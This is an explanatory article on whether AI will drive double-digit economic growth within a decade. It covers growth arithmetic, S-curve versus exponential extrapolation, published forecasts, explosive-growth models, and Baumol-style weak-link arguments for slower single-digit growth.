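# Will AI transform the economy and science within a decade? Exponential trends, growth forecasts and the case for slow diffusion

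## What is being forecast, and the arithmetic of growth

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming, translating or reading medical scans. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, economists and AI developers have published many widely differing forecasts of AI's effect on national economies. Many people inside AI companies expect economic growth of 10% a year or more within about a decade, along with decades' worth of scientific progress. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15%. Many economists expect AI to speed up growth but keep it below 10%, and Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider 4 to 5% a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Others expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity and computers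 did, adding at most a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth before the mid-2030s.

For comparison, government agencies and private forecasters typically expect the US economy to grow by 2.0% a year over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents that pursue a goal over many steps on their own. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Their skills remain uneven. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), AI passes medical licensing and bar exams but struggles to fold laundry when it controls a robot.

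### What the growth figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (GDP)* defines it as the value of everything that industry and government produce, minus the value of what they use up in producing it. A loaf of bread counts, but the flour in it isn't counted separately. Growth forecasts nearly always concern real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for inflation.

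An economy can grow because people work more hours or because each hour yields more. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, which includes machines, buildings and software. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates the difference with three firms. Alice's firm digs a mile of trench a day with ten workers. Bob's digs the same length with two workers and an excavator, so its labour productivity is five times as high. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so the two firms have the same TFP. Carlos's firm has the same inputs as Bob's but digs a mile and a half a day. Its TFP is therefore 50% higher, for a reason the inputs don't capture, perhaps better scheduling.

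Economists use TFP growth as their usual gauge of technical progress, though it also picks up better management and economies of scale. The formula that links it to labour productivity, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, is roughly this:

growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour worked) + (labour's share of income × improvement in the skills and experience of the workforce)

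Suppose capital earns a third of all income, capital per hour grows by 3% a year, TFP grows by 1% a year, and the workforce's skill level stays the same. Labour productivity then grows by 2% a year, close to the 2.1% that US businesses outside farming have averaged since 1947. Output grows at that rate plus the growth rate of hours worked.

None of these measures tracks AI's capability, which is what a system can do when someone tests it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use, and it can lag far behind capability. In medical imaging, for example, AI reads scans more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to use it has to deal with device regulations, malpractice liability and insurers' billing codes. Even if the hospital adopts it, GDP doesn't change if the radiologists fill the hours they save with paperwork. Any forecast of AI's economic effect is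 therefore a joint forecast of capability and diffusion, as Karger and colleagues point out, even when its author discusses only one of them.

### Four shapes of growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage, so that it doubles at regular intervals. A logistic curve, also called an S-curve or sigmoid, looks exponential at first, passes an inflection point after which the gains shrink, and levels off at a ceiling. Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential because the percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Here are all four, starting from 1, with two ceilings for the logistic curve.

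| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (add 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Exponential (double) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 31.0 | 60.2 | 114 | 204 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 24.4 | 39.3 | 56.4 | 72.1 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 8 | infinite |

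The hyperbolic row grows more slowly than any other at first. Its first doubling takes four periods, its second two and its third one. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the value grows without limit as the end of the eighth period approaches.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) sets out the equations behind the curves, which differ by one term. In each, N is the quantity and dN/dt is the speed at which it grows. Exponential growth follows dN/dt = N/T, where T is a constant, so doubling the quantity doubles the speed. Logistic growth follows dN/dt = (N/T)(1 − N/K), where K is the ceiling. The term in the second bracket stays close to 1 while N is small and shrinks to 0 as N approaches K. Hyperbolic growth follows dN/dt = N²/C, where C is another constant, so doubling the quantity quadruples the speed. The solution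 is N = C/(t* − t), which becomes infinite at the date t*.

A hyperbolic trend reaches infinity at a finite date, which no real quantity can do, so the trend has to break before then. In the most famous example, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola in 1960 to some two thousand years of population estimates and found that the number of people would approach infinity on 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday), and the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way, as the biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. World population was doubling about every 30 years at the time of the calculation. The formula implied a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end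 on Nov. 13, 2026*.

The forecast did well until the 1990s. Using data up to 2023, Yakovenko finds that population fits a hyperbola well from 1700 to 2000, then departs from it, and expects population to peak around 2030. The close fit over three centuries did not indicate when the trend would end. Von Foerster himself seems to have expected some social or biological brake on growth, to judge by Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*.

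World output has a similar history. The growth rate of gross world product, the GDP of all countries together, first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021). If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, within a few decades. A curve that Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted to the series reaches infinity by 2047, and Roodman (2026) gives 2047 as the median year of the explosion in a model with random shocks. But output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year since 1900. For the near future, Davidson puts more weight on this steady growth, because the data behind it are more recent and better than the estimates of world output going back to 5000 BCE.

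### Why the ceiling is invisible from below

At period 3 in the table, the exponential has reached 8, the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 has reached 7.9, and the one with a ceiling of 100 has reached 7.5. If the measurements are off by 10%, nobody can tell which curve the data come from. By period 8, the three curves have reached 256, 204 and 72.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data from a logistic curve carry a lot of information about the growth rate but almost none about the term that slows growth, because that term has hardly begun to act. Better measurement doesn't always help. Some S-curves grow exactly exponentially up to half their ceiling and slow only after that, so even an infinite number of perfect observations from the exponential stretch would fit a low ceiling and a high one equally well.

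People who fit S-curves to unfinished growth also tend to underestimate the ceiling. Their fits put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, whenever they are made. The geologist M. King Hubbert forecast in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but production kept rising, and a growing number of papers announced an imminent peak. A July 2020 forecast put the eventual total of COVID-19 infections worldwide at 14.12 million. By September 2021, when Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times that.

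Forecasting continued exponential growth is still risky, because data that can't reveal a ceiling can't rule one out either. The main remedy Sandberg and colleagues offer is to understand what drives the growth and what it will run short of. In AI, the research group METR found that the length of task systems can complete was growing exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and got an inflection point in June 2025, already in the past, though they accept that the data alone can't exclude either curve. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released departed from their forecast.

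### From levels to rates

Growth rates mislead because small differences compound. Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer the economy will be in 15 years, then working out the rate. If the economy will be m times as large after n years, the yearly growth rate is m^(1/n) − 1. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that becomes ten times as large in that time grows by 16.6% a year, and at that pace it will be a hundred times as large after 30 years.

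| Growth per year | Size after ten years (start = 100) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 122 | 35 |
| 5% | 163 | 14 |
| 15% | 405 | 5 |
| 30% | 1,379 | 2.6 |

The required rate also depends on when growth speeds up. If the economy keeps growing at 2% a year for the first five of those 15 years, it must then grow by 6.1% a year for the remaining ten to double, or by 24.7% a year to become ten times as large.

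Forecasting that growth will reach a certain rate by some year is a much weaker claim than forecasting that rate for every year until then. In an illustration from AI Frontiers, growth is 2% in the first year, 8% in the fifth and 25% in the tenth. If growth rises smoothly between those years, the economy ends up about 2.7 times its starting size, an average of a little over 10% a year. Ten years at 25% would make it more than nine times its starting size.

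### The published forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a draft by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), lists fourteen of the main forecasts made from March 2023 to September 2025, most of them for roughly the following ten years. The lowest, from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, is 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, or no more than 0.71% in total over the decade. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates 0.15 points. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast 0.68 to 1.3 points, the bank Goldman Sachs 1.5, and Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek 2.8. The next highest forecasts are 18 points, from Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30, from a model called GATE by the research organisation Epoch AI.

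Twelve of the fourteen forecasts are below 3 points, and none falls between 2.8 and 18. But the twelve are not all independent. Economists at the International Monetary Fund apply Acemoglu's method to European data, as does an estimate for the euro area, and the Bank for International Settlements takes its key assumption from Goldman Sachs and from Baily and his co-authors.

The numbers don't all measure the same thing, either. Acemoglu's is TFP and Goldman Sachs's is labour productivity. Economists at the OECD put AI's contribution in the United States at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year in TFP, which becomes 0.4 to 0.9 in labour productivity. The two figures at the top are total growth rates, although the column is for extra growth, and both depend on conditions. Korinek and Suh get their 18% in a scenario where AI automates all work within 20 years. In GATE, growth in world output reaches 30%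 a year by 2035 under the default settings, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

Researchers disagree about why the forecasts differ so much. According to Karger and colleagues, Cunningham attributes the differences mainly to disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff and other experts, asking for forecasts under fixed assumptions about AI capability. They concluded that most of the disagreement about the long run is instead about how highly capable AI would affect the economy.

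## The case for double-digit growth within a decade

Amodei gave his figure of 10 to 15% a year in an interview with the New York Times in February 2026. In an essay the month before, he had suggested sustained growth of 10 to 20% once AI meaningfully speeds up science, according to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. In October another Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, cited internal company models in which US GDP rises from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. Clark admitted that this sounds very outlandish, according to The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026). If both figures are in the same prices, they imply growth of about 10% a year for four years. Moll and Imas point out that Anthropic's model produces double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

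Other forecasts are far higher. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year or more, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s, perhaps more than once. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI takes over AI research within a few years and transforms the economy soon after. The essay *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research* gives about 60% odds to growth like that in *AI 2027*, which it estimates at well above 10% a year and possibly above 100%.

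In the scenario Aschenbrenner describes in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, AI systems first automate AI research and so produce much better AI. The better systems then solve robotics, which he considers mainly a software problem. Billions of AI researchers do a century's worth of research and development in a few years, and robot-run factories build more factories. He grants that laws may require lawyers and doctors to be human, that people may want human nannies and that many will resist the robot factories, which would hold down overall GDP. He still expects an industrial boom wherever people remove the barriers, for instance in military production, where competition might force them to.

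Aschenbrenner also writes that such growth rates follow fairly directly from economists' models. Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory doesn't rule them out, though they don't expect them soon.

### Labour that output can buy

A country can turn part of this year's output into more machines for next year. It can't turn output into more workers, or only slowly, through births and immigration. As machines pile up, each worker has more of them to run and every additional machine adds less. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, start from a textbook formula:

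Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, L is the number of workers, K is capital and A is TFP. Doubling capital alone raises output by 23%, while doubling capital and workers together doubles it.

If AI systems and robots could do everything human workers do, firms could use their output to build more workers as well as more machines. Doubling both would double output, which firms could reinvest to double both again, without diminishing returns.

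If K includes the machine workers, the formula shrinks to Y = AK, where A now stands for output per unit of capital. The economy then grows at this rate:

growth = (saving rate × A) − depreciation

Suppose people save and invest 25% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital today is worth about three and a half times a year's output, so A is 1/3.5, or 0.29.

| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth per year |
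|---|---|
| $0.29 (today's ratio) | 2.1% |
| $0.60 | 10% |
| $1.00 | 20% |
| $1.40 | 30% |

At today's ratio of output to capital, an economy run entirely by machines would grow about as fast as the United States does now. It could sustain that rate without new technology or a larger population, but growth wouldn't be explosive. Doubling the saving rate to 50% would raise growth only to 9%. To grow by 20% at the original saving rate, the economy would need to produce a dollar of output a year from each dollar of capital, including machine workers, so machine labour would have to be cheap as well as capable.

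New ideas would add to this. In the models that Erdil and Besiroglu favour, part of output funds research, which raises TFP. Ideas get harder to find as research goes on, and for the US economy they use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises TFP by only about 25%. Even so, if doubling all the machines and machine workers doubles output, the additional gain from research makes growth hyperbolic. Growth would still be hyperbolic if doubling these inputs raised output by only a little over 60%.

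### How cheap a machine worker has to be

Erdil and Besiroglu also work out the threshold when technology stands still. Let s be the saving rate and c the cost of an AI system that does one person's work. Ignoring depreciation, growth reaches 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

They put c, the cost of a machine worker, at about $15,000, using 2023 chip prices and an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, a saving rate of 20%, which is normal for Western countries, is just enough. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is also plausible, c rises to $150,000 and the same saving rate gives only 6% growth. By the same formula, double-digit growth requires c to be below about $72,000.

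The $15,000 doesn't include robot bodies or the rise in chip prices that a rush to build AI workers would cause. But the cost of computation was halving every two and a half years, and at that rate it would fall tenfold in about eight years. The bigger assumption is that AI software will get as much work out of a given amount of computation as a brain does.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast the whole system of physical production could reproduce itself if AI and robots did all the work with today's production methods. It uses government statistics for 398 US industries, which record how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more steel, electricity and machinery. A humanoid robot that costs $30,000 and works nearly around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks. The table gives the system's doubling times, with each row adding one obstacle.

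| Obstacle added | Years to double, today's operating hours | Years to double, round-the-clock staffing |
|---|---|---|
| None, labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining gets harder and fossil fuels dearer | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Building factories and equipment takes time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume about half of output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Even the slowest case means growth of about 26% a year. The author concludes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen, which is "a claim about technology rather than economics". This is the advocates' strongest point, but the growth rates assume an economy already rebuilt for growth. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of US output today to 17%, at the expense of services and consumer goods. The author expects that shift to take several years, a large part of a decade,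 even with full automation.

### Growth before full automation

If growth accelerated only once AI could do every task, the last few tasks that are hard to automate could delay it indefinitely. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore consider an economy in which AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost and people do the rest. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily cheap tasks can replace expensive ones. When it is below one, the tasks that stay expensive limit output.

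With an elasticity of 0.5, output still rises a hundredfold. It rises tenfold because nine tenths of the work no longer limits it, and tenfold again because everyone who did that work moves to the remaining tenth. Output grows 58% a year if this rise takes ten years, and just under 10% a year if it takes fifty.

Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than their others. In it, they assume a practically unlimited supply of AI labour, but they estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. If AI supplied only nine times as much labour as people do now, output could rise tenfold at most. They also take the elasticity of substitution between tasks from studies of substitution between labour and capital.

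Epoch AI's GATE model combines these mechanisms in a simulation of the world economy. *GATE* (2025), the paper that documents it, describes a loop with three stages:

1. Investment pays for chips, data centres and research into better hardware and software. Together these determine "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
2. Effective compute determines what share of all work tasks AI can do, and how many digital workers are available for each.
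3. People, AI and other capital produce output, and part of it goes back into stage 1.

In the model, a planner who foresees the future chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Building up capital quickly costs extra. The model leaves out technical progress unrelated to AI and the possibility that developers will run short of training data.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated roughly 50 to 70%. They then added three frictions, assuming that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so invest less, that investors don't know how much work AI will ever be able to do, and that workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks. With all three frictions, automating 40% of tasks still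 produces growth of 12% a year, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the 20th century. Growth still becomes explosive at around full automation.

Potlogea and Ho don't take the dates literally. In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The run also has $25 trillion invested in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Limiting what developers can capture and adding uncertainty for investors only lowers this to about 15% of output. They see this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they concede that investors may be seeing obstacles that the model lacks. Such obstacles would also affect the growth figures, because GATE's fast growth depends on the enormous investment. Sceptics add that the model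 leaves out slow diffusion and the separate problem of building robots, while some AI researchers think its assumptions about AI improving itself are too cautious.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares two hypothetical economies from 2025 to 2045. In one, AI remains a set of tools that help people work. In the other, AI agents do tasks on their own at least as well as people and can copy themselves. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and 2.6 points faster in the median run. By 2045 it is about 3.6 times as large.

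The average is higher than the median because growth explodes in a minority of runs. A steady gap of 3.8 points would only make the economy about twice as large after 20 years, but in some runs it ends up larger by several orders of magnitude. In runs where agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, the gap reaches 25 points or more by 2045. The gap depends mostly on how many agents a given amount of computing can support and on how much the economy invests in computing. Sytsma presents the two economies as boundary cases, not predictions, and assumes that developers solve AI's safety problems and that the transition has no major costs. Even with those assumptions, adding the median gap to today's growth of about 2% gives less than 5% a year. RAND's simulations thus show how double-digit growth could happen, but in most of them autonomous agents alone don't produce it.

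### The argument from long-run history

Advocates also argue that growth has sped up before, and for the same reason. In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer modelled a world in which technology limits how many people the land can feed. Better technology supports more people, more people have more ideas, and those ideas improve technology further. Growth in this model keeps accelerating, as it does in the estimates of world output that Roodman fitted his curve to.

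The acceleration stopped when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy explains that, as a result, higher output stopped leading to more labour in the late 19th century. Capital and technology kept growing, but the two alone didn't have increasing returns, so growth settled at a steady rate. If AI can replace workers, higher output could once again lead to more labour.

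The data on early output are weak, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel has questioned whether they are good enough to show a smooth acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the model's fit to the distant past is debatable, but think it captures the main dynamics.

Aschenbrenner relies on a coarser pattern that needs less precise data. The economist Robin Hanson divided history into eras of steady growth, in which the world economy doubled every 230,000 years under hunting, every 860 under farming, every 58 in the early age of science and commerce, and every 15 under industry. If it grew 30% a year, it would double about six times as fast as under industry. That speed-up would be larger than the last one but smaller than the two before it. The comparison is less favourable in percentage points, because going from 3% to 30% would add 27 points to annual growth, while all of the acceleration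 since prehistory has added only a few.

A second objection is that US output per person has grown at a steady 2% a year since about 1870, even with the arrival of electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this point in *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022), on the blog Marginal Revolution, in response to a prediction that AI would lift US growth above 20% within ten years. Inventions after 1870 created an entirely different world in fifty years, yet Cowen knows of no extreme GDP or productivity figures from that time.

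Advocates reply that none of those inventions could replace workers in general. An electric motor replaces muscle in certain tasks, but people still do the rest, so the advocates' theory also predicts steady growth for the 20th century. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu adds that acceleration on this scale is something of a historical norm, and that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. But those countries could copy existing technology, which the leading economy can't do.

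The steady 2% growth is therefore weak evidence against the theory, but it doesn't support the theory either, since many others fit the data from the same century. Clancy worries that a model becomes less reliable the further it moves from the conditions it was built to explain. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite this as a reason not to be highly confident. FAI's *the limits to explosive growth* treats their paper and Davidson's as useful thought experiments with limited methods.

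### From this century to this decade

Most of this theory concerns what happens after AI can replace workers, and the people who developed it have been cautious about when that will be. In 2021 Davidson tentatively estimated a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100.

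Growth forecasts for the next ten years also depend on how fast AI progresses. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) lists "Trust the trendlines" as one of Aschenbrenner's main messages. In a schedule he described as somewhat slower than his main one, AI speeds up AI research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, automates more than 90% of it a year later and leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in 2028 or 2029. He expected robotics to add a few years at most. A ten-year delay in that schedule would make the forecast for the coming decade wrong without affecting the growth theory.

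Governments could also slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it unlikely that regulation would block explosive growth altogether, because a country that held back would miss out on so much wealth and military power. Their closest precedent is England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out from the 1780s until the government gave up in the 1840s. But keeping technology from crossing a border is much harder than enforcing a rule that only a licensed human may sign a prescription, and such a rule needs to last only ten years to affect a ten-year forecast.

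Some advocates have bet money on the timing. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The bet is profitable for them on average if the chance of such a year is above 20%, so they don't have to think it likely. They could also win even if growth over the whole decade averages less than 10%, because a single year of fast growth is enough.

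## The case for faster but single-digit growth

Benjamin Moll took the other side of that bet, though he and Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. They still consider growth of 4 to 5% a year the sensible baseline, because better technology raises GDP only through several slower steps, any of which can hold growth back.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* lists Moll's own stake as $40,000, against $10,000 from MacAskill. Andrew Ho put up the other $200,000 on Moll's side, and Imas isn't part of the bet. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession can't win the bet. AI systems don't count as people, even if official statistics one day include them. The bet settles only whether growth becomes explosive, so Moll would win if growth ran at 8% a year until the end of 2033, even though his baseline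 would have been much too low.

### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses this comparison, quoted in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), to explain weak links. These are tasks that a new technology doesn't speed up, so they limit the gain from all the others. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones writes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

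In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how uneven productivity growth can slow a whole economy. Productivity rose quickly on farms and in factories, so their products became cheaper. People bought more of them, but not enough to make up for the lower prices, so the share of GDP from farming and manufacturing fell. Spending moved to services where productivity rose slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As the slow sectors take up more of the economy, overall growth falls towards their rate.

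Suppose people spend half their money on things that machines can make and half on personal care, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. This means that when machine-made things become 10% cheaper relative to care, people buy only about 5% more of them relative to care. Workers whom the machines replace move into care.

| Price of machine-made things | Their share of spending | Size of the economy |
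|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1/10 | 24% | 2.3 |
| 1/100 | 9% | 3.3 |
| 1/1,000 | 3% | 3.8 |
| 0 | 0% | 4 |

The first tenfold fall in price more than doubles the economy, while the third adds only about 14%. Moll and Imas also say that GDP may not count some of the benefit people get from AI, so living standards could improve more than measured GDP does.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) builds a model of automation around Baumol's idea. Each year, machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do, so automation approaches 100%. This raises the share of income going to the machines' owners, but automated products also keep getting cheaper, which lowers it. In the paper's example, the owners' share levels off at about a third, workers continue to earn the other two thirds, and the economy grows at a steady rate.

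The model offers one explanation of why US growth stayed near 2% through a century of continual automation. Whether the two forces balance depends on how quickly automation spreads compared with how quickly its products get cheaper, and Aghion and colleagues write that economists don't yet know enough to settle this.

### How high the ceiling is

The largest possible gain depends on two numbers. Let s be the share of spending that goes to tasks AI makes free, and let σ (sigma) be the elasticity of substitution. If σ is below one, output can rise at most by the factor

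(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

This combines the two gains in Erdil and Besiroglu's example of an economy that is 90% automated. Removing the limit that the free tasks set on output multiplies it by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), and moving their workers and machines to the remaining tasks multiplies it by a further 1/(1 − s). With s at 0.3 and σ at 0.5, each gain is a factor of 1.43, so output rises by a factor of 2.04. As σ approaches zero, people want the free things only in fixed proportion to everything else, so the first gain disappears and output rises by a factor of only 1.43.

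| Share of spending that becomes free | Ceiling, σ near 0 | Ceiling, σ = 0.3 | Ceiling, σ = 0.5 | Yearly growth if σ = 0.5 and it takes 10 years | The same over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 | 1.66 | 2.04 | 7.4% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 58% | 16.6% |

These rates add to growth from other sources and last only until the economy reaches the ceiling. After that, growth depends on how quickly productivity improves in the remaining tasks.

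A ceiling doesn't rule out double-digit growth for a decade. If other sources keep adding 2% a year, average growth of 10% a year over ten years would require AI to make 31% of all spending free with σ at 0.5, 41% with σ at 0.3, or 53% with σ near zero.

Those shares are large compared with that of software, the industry AI is changing fastest, which makes up about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that if AI did everything software now does, and did it with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by about 2% with σ at 0.5, and by less with σ at 0.3. Moll and Imas suspect that many predictions of double-digit growth come from people who extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy.

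Jones and Tonetti then consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, and assume it accounts for a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, they find that making all of it free would raise GDP by less than 20%. But they hold the rest of the economy fixed, so the people who did this work produce nothing elsewhere. If those people all moved to other work and were just as productive there, GDP would rise by 78%.

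The difference is large enough to determine which of the rival forecasts is right. Here is what yearly growth would be if all cognitive work became free over ten years and other sources added 2% a year.

| σ | Displaced workers produce nothing elsewhere | Displaced workers are just as productive elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.2% | 10.6% |

Real workers would fall between the two columns. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that a software engineer may find it hard to become an electrician. Growth would therefore probably start near the left-hand column and move to the right as people retrained. Growth would be lower if AI services cost a lot or firms adopted them slowly, and higher if firms invested the extra output in more machines. Based on these figures, 4 to 5% is a reasonable forecast even for very capable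 AI, though growth could well be several points higher.

### Measuring the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti estimate σ indirectly, from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. A meta-analysis of these studies puts the average elasticity at 0.3, one recent paper finds 0.4 to 0.5 and another 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for σ. When machines get cheaper, firms also give them tasks that people used to do, so these figures overstate how easily one task can be substituted for another.

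Other economists have compared occupations instead, and some of their estimates are above one, as Korinek and colleagues acknowledge. In that case, making even one task free would allow output to grow without limit.

As computing gets cheaper, the share of the economy's income that computers earn for their owners should rise if σ is above one and fall if σ is below one. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This is good evidence that σ has been below one for the work computers do. It is weaker evidence about AI, because AI can take over tasks that earlier computers couldn't and because the data mostly predate the boom in AI data centres.

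### How quickly weak links disappear

The ceiling rises as machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti use US history to estimate how quickly that happens, and find that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

A firm switches a task from a person to a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains only afterwards, as the machine improves. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth between then and 2023 would not have happened, because the tasks already automated would have become so cheap that further improvements hardly mattered. In this account, growth has come from successively automating the tasks that held back output.

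A draft from March 2026 projects two futures. If AI continues the pattern of the private economy as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. The fast scenario begins with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual US rate, so its dates are probably too early.

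In this draft, growth in the fast scenario doesn't reach double digits before 2040, but the result is sensitive to the details. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth rises to 13% by 2040 in another version. The paper forecasts at least 30% by then, on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

The historical estimates depend on one shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines were doing in each decade. If automation went half as fast as the tool reported, the estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

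### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas write that double-digit growth requires all of these assumptions to hold:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI don't destroy economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research and development.

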